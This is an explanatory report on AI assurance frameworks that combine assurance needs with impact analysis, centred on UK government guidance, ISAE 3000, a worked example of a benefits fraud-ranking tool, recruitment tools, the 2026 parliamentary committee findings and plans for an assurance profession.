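# AI assurance frameworks that combine assurance needs with impact analysis: the UK approach and its counterparts

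## What AI assurance is and why it needs an analysis of impacts

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so that others can rely on the result. Governments in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and Singapore have published frameworks for this work, and so has MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. An assessor, the person or body that does the work, uses a framework to identify which properties a system needs to have. These properties, such as safety, traceability or explainability, are the system's assurance needs. Most frameworks also include some form of impact analysis, a structured judgement of whom the system may affect, how badly and how often.

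The definition's three verbs come from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Measuring means gathering data on how a system works, including its documentation. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, ideally against benchmarks in standards or regulators' guidelines. Communicating covers anything from an internal dashboard to a public report. MITRE's definition puts more weight on managing risk throughout a system's life, though the practical work overlaps considerably.

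### Where the idea comes from

Assurance began as a service in accountancy. Investors and lenders need to know whether a company's accounts are right, but they cannot check the books themselves, and the company has an interest in looking financially healthy. So an independent firm examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. Cyber security and quality management later adapted this arrangement, according to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The roadmap, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, argued for adapting it to AI as well.

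AI assurance is needed because people who buy an AI system, or who live with its decisions, mostly lack the information or skill to check its developer's claims. They may trust a system that does not deserve it and run risks they did not know about, or reject one that does and lose the benefit. To avoid both mistakes, somebody has to establish reliably whether the system is trustworthy and explain the evidence at a level that the people relying on it can follow. CDEI treats these as separate problems, one of information and one of communication. Even an excellent technical evaluation does not solve the communication problem if nobody outside the project team can understand it.

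CDEI admits that assurance has a mixed record in older fields. Finance and car manufacturing both had well-established checks when credit rating agencies gave triple-A ratings to mortgage-backed securities that turned out to be nearly worthless in 2008, and when Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures in testing.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have standards for what a piece of assurance work, or "engagement", should consist of. For anything other than audits and reviews of past financial information, the standard is *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, in effect since December 2015. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards that national bodies can adopt. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirm that a separate standard will replace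 ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An IAASB fact sheet (2025) states that ISAE 3000 will remain in use for other subjects, which would presumably include AI systems.

Suppose a government department that pays a benefit uses an AI tool to rank 20,000 claims a year for fraud review. The tool shows the ranking to a caseworker, and claimants may lose payments during a review.

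CDEI takes five elements of an engagement from the accounting profession. They hold up well against the full text of the standard, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which adds some useful detail:

1. Three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner (the assessor) examines it, and the user relies on the conclusion. For the benefits tool, the department would be the responsible party, an outside firm might be the assessor, and the users might be ministers or a regulator. ISAE 3000 requires at least these three and allows for more, such as a separate party that commissions the work.

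2. A subject matter that an assessor can identify and evaluate consistently. "The tool" is probably too loose. The accuracy of the ranking is one subject matter and the way caseworkers use it is another. An assessor may take on a single aspect, but ISAE 3000 advises checking whether more significant parts with less favourable results have gone unreported. CDEI saw a similar danger in AI, where companies can commission assurance selectively to protect their reputations.

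3. Suitable criteria, the benchmarks for the evaluation. They have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so "the ranking should be fair" is not yet a criterion. The choice matters a great deal, because different criteria give different results for the same subject. One of the standard's examples is customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

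4. Sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency is about quantity and appropriateness about quality. Evidence is ordinarily persuasive and seldom conclusive.

5. A written conclusion. ISAE 3000 has two strengths of conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion on the outcome itself. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, partly because practitioners test samples and rely on judgement.

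The accounting standard also requires that users have access to the criteria and that the engagement have a rational purpose, two conditions that the roadmap's list leaves out. If any precondition is missing and cannot be put in place, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

By that test, much of what people call AI assurance would not qualify. CDEI observed in 2021 that AI "auditing" lacked commonly accepted standards and so resembled advisory work, which relies heavily on the auditor's judgement. The UK government said in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". AI frameworks are also looser about independence. They often allow the assessor to work for the organisation that built or uses the system, whereas an accountant has to meet independence rules before accepting the work. Insiders have better access to the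 system and can catch problems early, but CDEI reasonably thought that business interests would often make their assessments insufficient for anyone outside the organisation.

### Audit, assessment, testing and certification

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. As a result, a law that requires an "assessment" could produce a workshop or a statistical test. This matters in the United States, where calls for independent assessment are growing, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

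Assurance is the broadest of these terms. The techniques below can provide evidence for it, and they become assurance when someone uses them to reach a conclusion that others can rely on.

- An audit checks a system, or the organisation around it, against requirements. The EU's Digital Services Act demands one every year from very large online platforms and search engines. The auditor must conclude with "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Bogen explains, and must report on inherent, control and detection risks, the same three headings that accountants use.

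- A risk assessment asks how likely harmful outcomes are and how serious they would be. Holistic AI, a British company, sells a platform that automates such assessments for businesses.

- An impact assessment asks how a system will affect people or society, for good or ill. Assessors usually do it before the system is in use. Canadian federal departments, for instance, must complete a questionnaire that sets an impact level for each automated decision system.

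- An impact evaluation looks back at the effects that a system has had. CDEI's own example, a Council of Europe impact assessment that organisations would repeat over time, is a loose fit. A closer one is Virginia Eubanks's ethnography *Automating Inequality*, which Bogen cites as an investigation of what predictive models did to poor communities in the United States.

- Performance testing compares a system's measured performance with a numerical requirement or benchmark. The company Fiddler offers continuous testing of this kind, with alerts when incoming data have drifted and a model needs retraining.

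- Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, person or organisation meets set requirements. In October 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, launched an AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). Accreditation sits one level above: it is a finding that the certifying body is itself competent, or in CDEI's phrase a way to "check the checkers".

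Risk assessment and impact assessment are the hardest to tell apart. In 2021, CDEI described a risk assessment as looking for things that might disrupt the business carrying it out, such as damage to its reputation. By 2024, the UK government had widened the term to include bias, privacy and malicious use. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treats the two as very similar, except that risk assessments look only at harmful outcomes. It also suggests asking of any such exercise, "a risk to who?" The AICPA's new certification covers business risk. A benefits department could carefully review its own financial and reputational exposure without considering what happens to a claimant whose payments stop.

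### Why a list of needs is not enough

An assessor uses a list of assurance needs to decide what to look for. The UK's list has five principles, from safety to contestability and redress. The assessor uses an impact analysis to decide which of these needs matter most in a particular use and how much evidence is enough. The UK government expects low-risk uses to need only a smaller range of techniques and high-risk uses to need a more robust combination, so someone has to assess how risky each use is.

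Accountants already consider impacts in assurance work. Under ISAE 3000, users need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and in some cases nothing less than reasonable assurance is enough. An error is "material" if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. The number of people affected is one factor a practitioner may weigh.

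But these judgements depend on the consequences for the report's users. This works reasonably well in a financial audit, since the investors who read the opinion also lose money if it is wrong. In the benefits case, ministers or a regulator read the report, while claimants bear the harm, perhaps without knowing that a report exists. CDEI's table of roles has "N/A" against affected individuals in the column on demonstrating trustworthiness. Arguably the best reason for adding an impact analysis to the accounting model is that assurance providers would otherwise set priorities according to the consequences for the report's users, rather than for the people the system affects.

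Without an analysis of impacts, a list of assurance needs has several problems. The simplest is that it does not show which needs matter most. ISAE 3000 gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. Whether it complied overall is a matter of judgement that depends on how significant the tenth provision was, so the count alone cannot settle it.

Bogen warns that a fixed taxonomy can omit important harms, lump harms together so that serious ones disappear, or present known and hypothetical problems as equally important. An organisation can then use the taxonomy as an excuse for not looking further. Bogen is writing about lists of harms, but a list of desirable properties seems open to the same abuse.

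Another problem is that performance tests can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the system's use. CDEI notes that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing, and concludes that risk and impact assessments have to complement the tests. Suppose the department had decided that the tool may misjudge 1 claim in 100, or 200 a year. A test could establish whether the tool stays within that limit, but whether the limit is tolerable depends on what happens to the claimants affected, how long they go without money and how easily they can get a mistake put right.

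### Why an impact analysis is not enough either

Open-ended exploration of impacts can turn up harms that nobody had thought to put on the list, though even a thorough study may not make the list unnecessary. Bogen recommends such exploration particularly for new or general-purpose technologies.

Nobody can easily tell whether such a study was any good. Without standard methods, critics can dismiss it as lacking rigour, and the people who conducted it have little to defend it with. They can also largely choose what to examine, so they can avoid whatever would reflect worst on their own product. Bogen adds that organisations may use an incomplete study to justify going ahead.

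An impact analysis on its own also leaves the assessor without criteria. It might establish that wrongly stopping someone's payments is the worst thing the benefits tool could contribute to, but not what the department must then demonstrate. Someone still has to turn that concern into needs, perhaps that staff can trace how a claim reached the top of the ranking and that a claimant can challenge the result, and then turn those needs into benchmarks that evidence can meet or fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes the related point that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them.

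CDEI is also wary of false certainty. No method can support an assessor's promise that a system will have no bad effects on society, and people who believe such a promise may take less care. Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system meets a requirement, works where the requirement is precise, but it cannot show that a benefits ranking is fair in every sense that claimants care about. Impact assessment is for effects that are still uncertain or hard to observe.

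Assurance and impact analysis therefore depend on each other, but combining them still requires judgement, and much depends on who exercises it. CDEI argues that where an assessment is subjective, neither the responsible party nor the assessor can set the criteria alone, and the user of the assurance has to agree to them. This again leaves out claimants unless somebody invites them to take part. Processes differ in whom they involve. In the Canadian government's process, the project team itself decides which risks come first, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, while a process for Britain's National Health Service includes a panel of patients, doctors and nurses.

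## The UK government's guidance: five principles and a choice of techniques

The UK government offers a set of principles, a choice of techniques for checking systems against them, and separate guides to tasks such as buying recruitment software, rather than a single assurance framework with a form and a final score. This approach began with the 2021 roadmap, in which CDEI described assurance as the "infrastructure" for checking whether organisations follow rules and principles set elsewhere. A white paper published in March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out the principles. In February 2024, the *Introduction to AI assurance* combined the principles and techniques, with the principles as the "what" and the techniques as part of the "how". CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT),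 which published most of this guidance.

### The five principles

The UK government applies the same five principles to every sector:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work in a safe, secure and robust way, and people should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.

- Appropriate transparency and explainability: systems should be "appropriately transparent and explainable".

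- Fairness: systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.

- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of the supply of AI systems, with clear lines of accountability throughout the life cycle.

- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, users and other affected people should be able to contest a decision or outcome that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm.

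The five principles are assurance categories, and an assessor still has to write specific needs under them. Accountability concerns who in the supply chain answers for a system. Contestability and redress also bears on accountability, because it concerns whether people affected by the system can hold anyone responsible.

Interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a result, falls under transparency and explainability. That principle has the least informative definition of the five. For the benefits tool, a caseworker might need to see which details moved a claim up the ranking, a claimant might need to know that a tool was involved, and an auditor might need access to the model. The department could provide any one of these and argue that it had been appropriately transparent.

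The government is more specific about the management practices it expects as a baseline. They include a named person responsible for data management and a way for staff at every level to raise concerns. The government also suggests a simple and effective appeals process for the public as a possible response to risks that an organisation has identified, but not as part of the baseline.

### Measuring, evaluating and communicating

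For the benefits tool, measuring would mean collecting error rates, records of how the department manages the tool, and information about its likely effects on different claimants. To evaluate the tool, the assessor would compare these findings with agreed benchmarks, such as a regulator's guidance on discrimination, and identify anything that needs fixing. The results might then go into a dashboard for the project team, a report for ministers and a public account of what the department had checked. The UK government mentions certification at this last step, but only as something for the long term.

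The government wants assessors to look at training data, models, systems and the "broader operational context". In the benefits case, the training data might be records of past investigations, which would reflect any tendency investigators had to suspect certain groups. The model turns a claim into a score, and the system is the software that shows the ranking to a caseworker. The operational context includes how much weight caseworkers give to a high rank and who is liable when it is wrong. Assessors can learn very little about that context from a good test result for the model, yet it is probably where much of the harm to claimants would arise.

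### The six techniques

The *Introduction* illustrates each of its six techniques with an invented case.

| Technique | What the assessor does | The government's example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies what might go wrong, including bias, privacy breaches, misuse and damage to reputation | An online education company wants to personalise its videos. Staff raise concerns in workshops and questionnaires, and internal auditors quantify the risks. |
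| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects on equality, human rights, the environment and other outcomes | A waste company adapts a public questionnaire before it installs a new sorting system, then publishes the results and its planned remedies. |
| Bias audit | Examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias | An outside auditor finds that a hiring tool favours applicants from one area, which may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. |
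| Compliance audit | Reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies, regulations and the law | A manufacturer checks its products and processes against foreign rules before it starts exporting. |
| Conformity assessment | Establishes whether a product meets set requirements, normally before it goes on sale | A technology company has an accredited body certify its products and keep checking them. |
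| Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies a specific requirement | A bank hires consultants to verify an updated model that supports mortgage decisions. |

Risk assessment and impact assessment suit uncertain effects on society because they rely on judgement about things nobody can yet observe. As CDEI points out, an assessor can check whether the organisation followed a standard process and acted on the harms it foresaw. The assessor cannot vouch for the accuracy of the forecast. Compliance audits, conformity assessments and formal verification suit properties already defined as specific requirements.

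Bias audits are harder to classify because they combine a simple measurement, such as how often a tool rejects men and women, with a difficult judgement about whether the difference is unfair. The UK government includes "Is some bias acceptable?" among the questions for a bias audit, and refers readers to international standards for help answering it. It also admits that most bias audits measure purely technical or statistical notions of fairness. DSIT and the innovation agency Innovate UK have run a Fairness Innovation Challenge to encourage broader methods.

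Formal verification would not reveal that the bank in the mortgage example had chosen the wrong requirements, or that its staff would misread the model's output. The *Introduction* therefore overstates what the bank's verification process can do when it says the process ensures that any potential risks or errors come to light before the system is in use.

### Impact assessment and impact evaluation

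DSIT's related *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which dates from June 2023, is a searchable collection of real case studies. DSIT links each case to the relevant principles but does not endorse the techniques or the organisations. The portfolio's list of techniques leaves out risk assessment and adds certification, performance testing and impact evaluation.

DSIT distinguishes impact assessment from impact evaluation by timing. Its table of life cycle stages lists impact assessment at every stage from scoping to live operation, and impact evaluation only in live operation and retirement. Both can therefore happen while a system is running. An assessment might anticipate the effects of a planned change, while an evaluation would establish the effects the system has already had.

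Suppose an impact assessment of the benefits tool predicted that wrongly flagged claimants would wait two weeks for their money. An evaluation could establish how long they actually waited, and how many of them would have faced a review without the tool.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) explains how to carry out an evaluation, which the portfolio does not. It is for central government and public services, and it supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general guidance on evaluation. The 2024 guidance does not cover tests against technical benchmarks, which can provide useful evidence but cannot establish whether introducing a tool changed anything for the public.

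The department would have to start well before launch by writing a "theory of change", an account of how the tool should produce its intended effects, what each step assumes and what might go wrong. For the benefits tool, the theory might be that the tool ranks claims, caseworkers open the highest-ranked ones first, they find more fraud in the same number of hours, and the department saves money. One assumption is that caseworkers check the claims properly instead of trusting the ranking. A possible unintended consequence is that honest claimants lose payments.

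The department would also need a baseline record of how caseworkers chose claims before the tool arrived and what the results were. The government warns that a baseline can be hard to establish where AI replaces complex or subjective work.

Evaluators should then consider an experiment before any other method. AI tools suit experiments because a digital service can control who gets access and when. The department might randomly assign 10,000 of its 20,000 yearly claims to the tool and let caseworkers select from the rest as before. Because the groups would otherwise differ only by chance, the department could attribute any clear difference in fraud found, or in honest claimants left without money, to the tool.

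The government also wants evaluations to detect different effects on different groups, which requires larger samples. A minority that made up 2% of claimants would contribute only about 200 claims to each half of the experiment. Randomisation raises ethical questions, and the government encourages evaluators to consult an ethics committee while designing the study.

A statistical comparison may still be possible if the tool is already in use everywhere. If caseworkers review every claim above a fixed score, for example, evaluators could compare claimants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar in most other respects. This "regression discontinuity" design would give a decent estimate of how a review affects borderline claimants, but not those with the highest scores. If the department introduces the tool one office at a time, evaluators can compare changes in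 offices that have it with changes in those that don't.

When a tool is introduced as part of a larger reform, evaluators may have to gather evidence from several sources and test it against the theory of change. This approach can explain how the tool made a difference and for whom, but it does not aim to measure the size of the effect precisely.

Because AI tools change after launch, the government recommends quick studies during the initial roll-out and regular evaluations afterwards. It admitted in the same document that few impact evaluations of AI had yet taken place.

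### A recruitment tool from purchase to use

The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) sets out techniques for each stage of buying and using a tool. Its fictional examples involve several products, but the sequence works for a single employer that wants software to score applicants on their CVs and cover letters.

1. Before going to tender, the employer decides what problem it wants to solve and whether AI is appropriate. It carries out an impact assessment and, because the tool will process personal data, a data protection impact assessment. It also writes a governance framework that names who is accountable. In one example, an employer that wants a tool for writing job descriptions consults potential applicants, who worry that its wording will put qualified people off. The employer responds by having a trained member of staff review every description.

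2. While choosing a supplier, the employer asks for evidence. This may include a bias audit, performance tests, a risk assessment and a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data and limitations. One supplier's audit of a CV-scoring system shows that it may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The employer buys it anyway but sends applicants who declare a disability to a manual review, and the supplier agrees to repeat the audit every six months.

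3. Before full deployment, the employer runs a pilot with varied users. It repeats the performance tests, updates the impact assessment to cover the product it actually bought, and trains its staff. In one pilot, a ranking tool performs 20% worse than it did during procurement, apparently because of the way the employer labels its data. In a separate case, 40% of applicants had not realised that AI was involved, so the employer puts a notice beside the button for uploading a CV.

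4. In live operation, the employer repeats the performance tests and bias audits and gives applicants a way to report problems. One supplier finds that the number of female applicants has dropped after an update to its software, and reverses the update while it investigates.

The repetition is probably the most useful part of this advice, because a supplier's test results only show how a tool performs on the supplier's data. The pilot is often the first chance to test it on the buyer's data.

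An overall accuracy figure can still conceal a gap between groups. In another of the government's examples, a supplier claims that its transcription tool is 97% accurate for native English speakers. A test on a mixed group of native and non-native speakers gives 95%, which the employer accepts because its human benchmark is 90%. If the 97% claim was correct and half the words came from non-native speakers, accuracy for those speakers would be 93%. That would still beat the benchmark, but it would be four percentage points lower than for native speakers. Elsewhere in the guide, the government does advise buyers to ask for results by group.

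The government also lists the principles that each technique supports. It connects contestability and redress with governance frameworks, staff training, transparency and user feedback, but not with any of the tests, audits or assessments. An employer could therefore complete all of these checks and still know little about whether a rejected applicant could get a mistake corrected. The government explains that transparency has to come first because applicants cannot contest a decision made with AI if they do not know that AI was used.

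### AI Management Essentials

Smaller companies told DSIT that they struggled to navigate the growing number of AI standards and frameworks. In response, DSIT published a questionnaire called AI Management Essentials for consultation in November 2024. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) explained that companies would answer multiple-choice questions about their internal processes, risk management and communication with staff and users. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions. The questionnaire covered the organisation rather than its AI products. Using it would be voluntary and would not lead to a certificate.

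DSIT also considered making the self-assessment compulsory for companies that sell AI to the government. This could have given suppliers a reason to follow part of the guidance, since those that could not demonstrate basic good practice might have lost business. Most of the 65 respondents liked the self-assessment, and an overwhelming majority thought that a procurement requirement would be a strong incentive. But most also acknowledged that it could put small firms at a disadvantage, and some pointed out that somebody would have to audit the answers. Companies that buy in their models added that they often cannot see how the supplier trained those models.

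The government abandoned the plan in February 2026. According to the consultation response, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), the government will neither publish the tool nor require it in procurement. DSIT concluded that the scope was too broad and said it would develop simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI.

Government project teams can use the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*. It contains a guide to risk assessment, a set of critical questions, a workbook for recording risks, and a monitoring dashboard. The government advises continuous risk management because AI systems keep changing and have no "final version" to validate.

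### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The main objection to the UK approach is that the guidance is voluntary, and that organisations that follow it never learn whether their systems are good enough. Expert witnesses made a broader version of this complaint to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that they called the approach "deregulatory" and said it would fail to deal with harms that AI can spread at scale.

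The government defends its approach by arguing that the risks of AI depend on where people use it. It therefore prefers to regulate outcomes, with existing regulators interpreting the five principles for their own sectors and applying lighter checks to low-risk uses. This is a fairly convincing argument against a universal pass mark. An accuracy of 90% may be fine for transcribing interviews, but a benefits tool with the same accuracy would misjudge 2,000 of every 20,000 claims it handled in a year.

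The defence works only if regulators set suitable limits for their sectors, and their capacity to do so is in doubt. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities relating to AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. It is also unclear who would set the limit for a benefits department. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, but neither seems an obvious body to decide how many honest claimants a fraud tool may flag.

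Calling the guidance "voluntary" is also only partly accurate, because several of the techniques help organisations meet legal duties. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and organisations that use personal data must comply with data protection law. The guidance itself does not oblige anyone to commission a bias audit or act on the results.

One of the recruitment examples supports the critics. An employer wants to use software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces during interviews. It consults applicants as part of a data protection impact assessment, and they say they would not expect, or necessarily want, the employer to use their facial data in this way. The employer explains the system better, lets people opt out and goes ahead. The assessment improves how the employer uses the software, but it has no standard for ruling the software out.

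### The Joint Committee's findings

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would ban this kind of software. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The report describes the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. People often do not know that AI is affecting them, which makes it hard to seek redress.

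The committee particularly criticises where responsibility falls. Existing laws mostly apply once a system is in use, and regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Developers can pass liability on to customers who know less about the product. The recruitment guidance has the same weakness, since it advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence but gives them no right to it.

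The report contains 20 recommendations to the government, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The most important is a dedicated AI bill, which would:

- sort systems by risk and put heavier obligations on the riskier ones;

- prohibit some uses, such as subliminal techniques, emotional inference and inappropriate profiling, with the exact list to follow a public consultation;

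- prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control;

- require prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights;

- make everyone in the supply chain carry out due diligence on high-risk systems, according to their role and the gravity of the risk;

- require organisations to disclose and explain their use of AI where it significantly affects people;

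- create a single independent regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

The committee mentions fraud detection in the benefits system as an existing use of AI. If the law classed the benefits ranking tool as high-risk, the department would need approval before using it, and its supplier would share the duty to look for harm. Claimants might also have a right to be told about the tool. Having a caseworker look at the ranking would not be enough, because the committee does not accept that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" counts as meaningful human involvement.

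These proposals would address the guidance's voluntary status more directly than its lack of a pass mark. The committee wants broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to update. But prior approval would at least require someone outside the department to decide whether the tool was acceptable, and to have some standard for deciding.

A second parliamentary committee reached similar conclusions about the most advanced AI models in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no defined risk thresholds, no independent verification of safety claims and no powers to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

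### The current government's position

The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared when ten organisations wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in mid-November to complain about the lack of AI regulation. They reminded him of his promise at the Labour Party conference to be "clear-eyed" about the risks of AI. Their letter was published on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

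Much of the UK's AI assurance policy predates Burnham, who took office in July 2026. The government's website now labels DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and the consortium described in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) began a month before Burnham took office. The label identifies the government that published the roadmap and does not mean that the roadmap has been withdrawn.

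One sign of continuity is that Kanishka Narayan, already the minister responsible for AI, kept the brief in a more senior post and now attends Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took this as a reason to think that its evidence was still relevant. Neither Narayan's promotion nor the Prime Minister's conference promise shows whether the government thinks assurance should become compulsory. In July 2024, the previous government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no AI bill has followed, so the voluntary guidance and the existing regulators remain in place by default.

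## Who may assess: the UK plan for an assurance profession

Anyone in Britain can set up as an AI assessor. The sector has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards, according to *One year on*, a notice for a September 2026 event held by techUK, the British technology trade association. The government wants to turn this work into a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need.

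### What an assessor needs to be believed

An assessor's conclusion is worth relying on only if the assessor is competent and independent, can see the relevant evidence, and uses a method that others can repeat.

To be competent to assess the benefits tool, someone would have to be able to test a statistical model, know enough law to recognise unlawful discrimination, and understand what caseworkers do with a high score. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied AI auditors' skills for DSIT, found that they must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Auditors who examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Few people will have all these skills, so a team is probably more realistic than a single expert.

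An assessor is independent if it has no stake in a favourable answer. Third-party assurance requires independence from both the developer and the organisation using the system, so neither the department nor its supplier could provide it for the benefits tool.

The access an assessor needs depends on the question. DSIT's list includes the system's requirements, training data, outputs, algorithm and parameters, and the records of how people oversee and update it. Documents alone might show that the department has an appeals procedure. To find out whether the tool flags disabled claimants more often than others, the assessor would need data on actual claims.

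A method is repeatable if a second assessor with the same evidence would reach roughly the same conclusion. Without repeatability, the department could respond to an unfavourable report by hiring a different assessor. The other three qualities are still necessary, because two assessors can follow the same procedure and both miss a problem in data that neither saw.

### Four barriers and a disputed market size

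DSIT's September 2025 roadmap names four barriers to a trustworthy market in third-party assurance: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, issues them. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

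Assurance firms struggle to recruit people with the right mix of knowledge, and small firms find it hardest. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

The information barrier has several causes. Clients worry about commercial secrets, prioritise releasing a product, or do not realise that their system poses a risk. Some have never kept the relevant records in a usable form. Others might share too much and create a security or privacy problem, because nobody has told them what an assessor needs.

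New AI capabilities require new tests, but outside firms often know little about how developers build their systems. DSIT also believes market incentives to invest in new methods are weak.

DSIT nevertheless describes a sizeable industry of 524 companies and 12,500 jobs, or about 24 jobs per company. It puts the industry's gross value added (the value of what firms produce, less the cost of what they buy in to produce it) at £1.01 billion in 2024.

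The same roadmap gives a much lower figure of 161 firms, from DSIT's first market analysis in November 2024, and does not explain the difference. Growth probably does not account for it, because the larger count appears beside an estimate for 2024 and the number of firms would have had to more than triple within months. A change of definition seems more plausible, since DSIT calls the 161 "UK-based assurance firms", whereas the 524 companies "operating in the market" could include foreign firms, or AI developers that sell some assurance alongside other products. Either way, the total is a poor measure of independent assessment, because DSIT acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

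The forecast needs similar caution. DSIT thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. A June 2026 announcement from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, includes both that figure and a statement by techUK's Sue Daley that the market could grow six-fold in a decade, which would bring it to about £6 billion.

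### Certifying people, processes or firms

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. Each would give a mark of approval to something different, and none would certify an AI product.

| Route | What would carry the mark | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person with suitable skills and qualifications | Clients could recognise competent staff, and newcomers would have a clearer career path | It depends on training and qualifications that are still patchy |
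| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | Different providers would work more consistently | It is slow and costly, and could fix methods in place while experts still disagree about them |
| Accreditation | A firm that tests, inspects or certifies | Customers at home and abroad would have a recognised sign of competence and impartiality | Few suitable standards exist, and firms offer very different services |

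Certifying processes would do the most to make assurance repeatable. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells audits of algorithms and datasets that measure bias using an international standard, and DSIT thinks a certificate against that standard could help show that such audits are consistent. But assurance firms often combine several techniques to suit one client, so a certificate for each technique would not necessarily cover the whole job. Certification may also be expensive, as it has been in cyber security. A 2021 survey of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the expense.

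DSIT began with people largely because it thinks the market is too immature for the other two routes. A consortium can write a code of ethics and a skills framework before anyone has settled the best way to audit an AI system. Even on this route, DSIT thinks it may be too early to set up a regulated industry body. Formal certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature. DSIT's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a common standard of competence for its profession and recognises specialisms within it.

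This order is sensible, but a well-qualified assessor may still use a private method that nobody else can check, depend on one client for most of their income, or never see the model. Professional rules could discourage the first two problems, but they cannot make a client give the assessor access to the model.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification bodies

Accreditation has advanced furthest for audits of AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for these systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

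ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under the general standard, a certification body must manage threats to its impartiality and cannot sell consultancy on management systems. It audits a new client in two stages, returns at least once a year and carries out a recertification audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including the knowledge auditors need and the time they should allow for an audit.

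An accreditation body can then check the certification body against both standards. DSIT reported in 2025 that UKAS was running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

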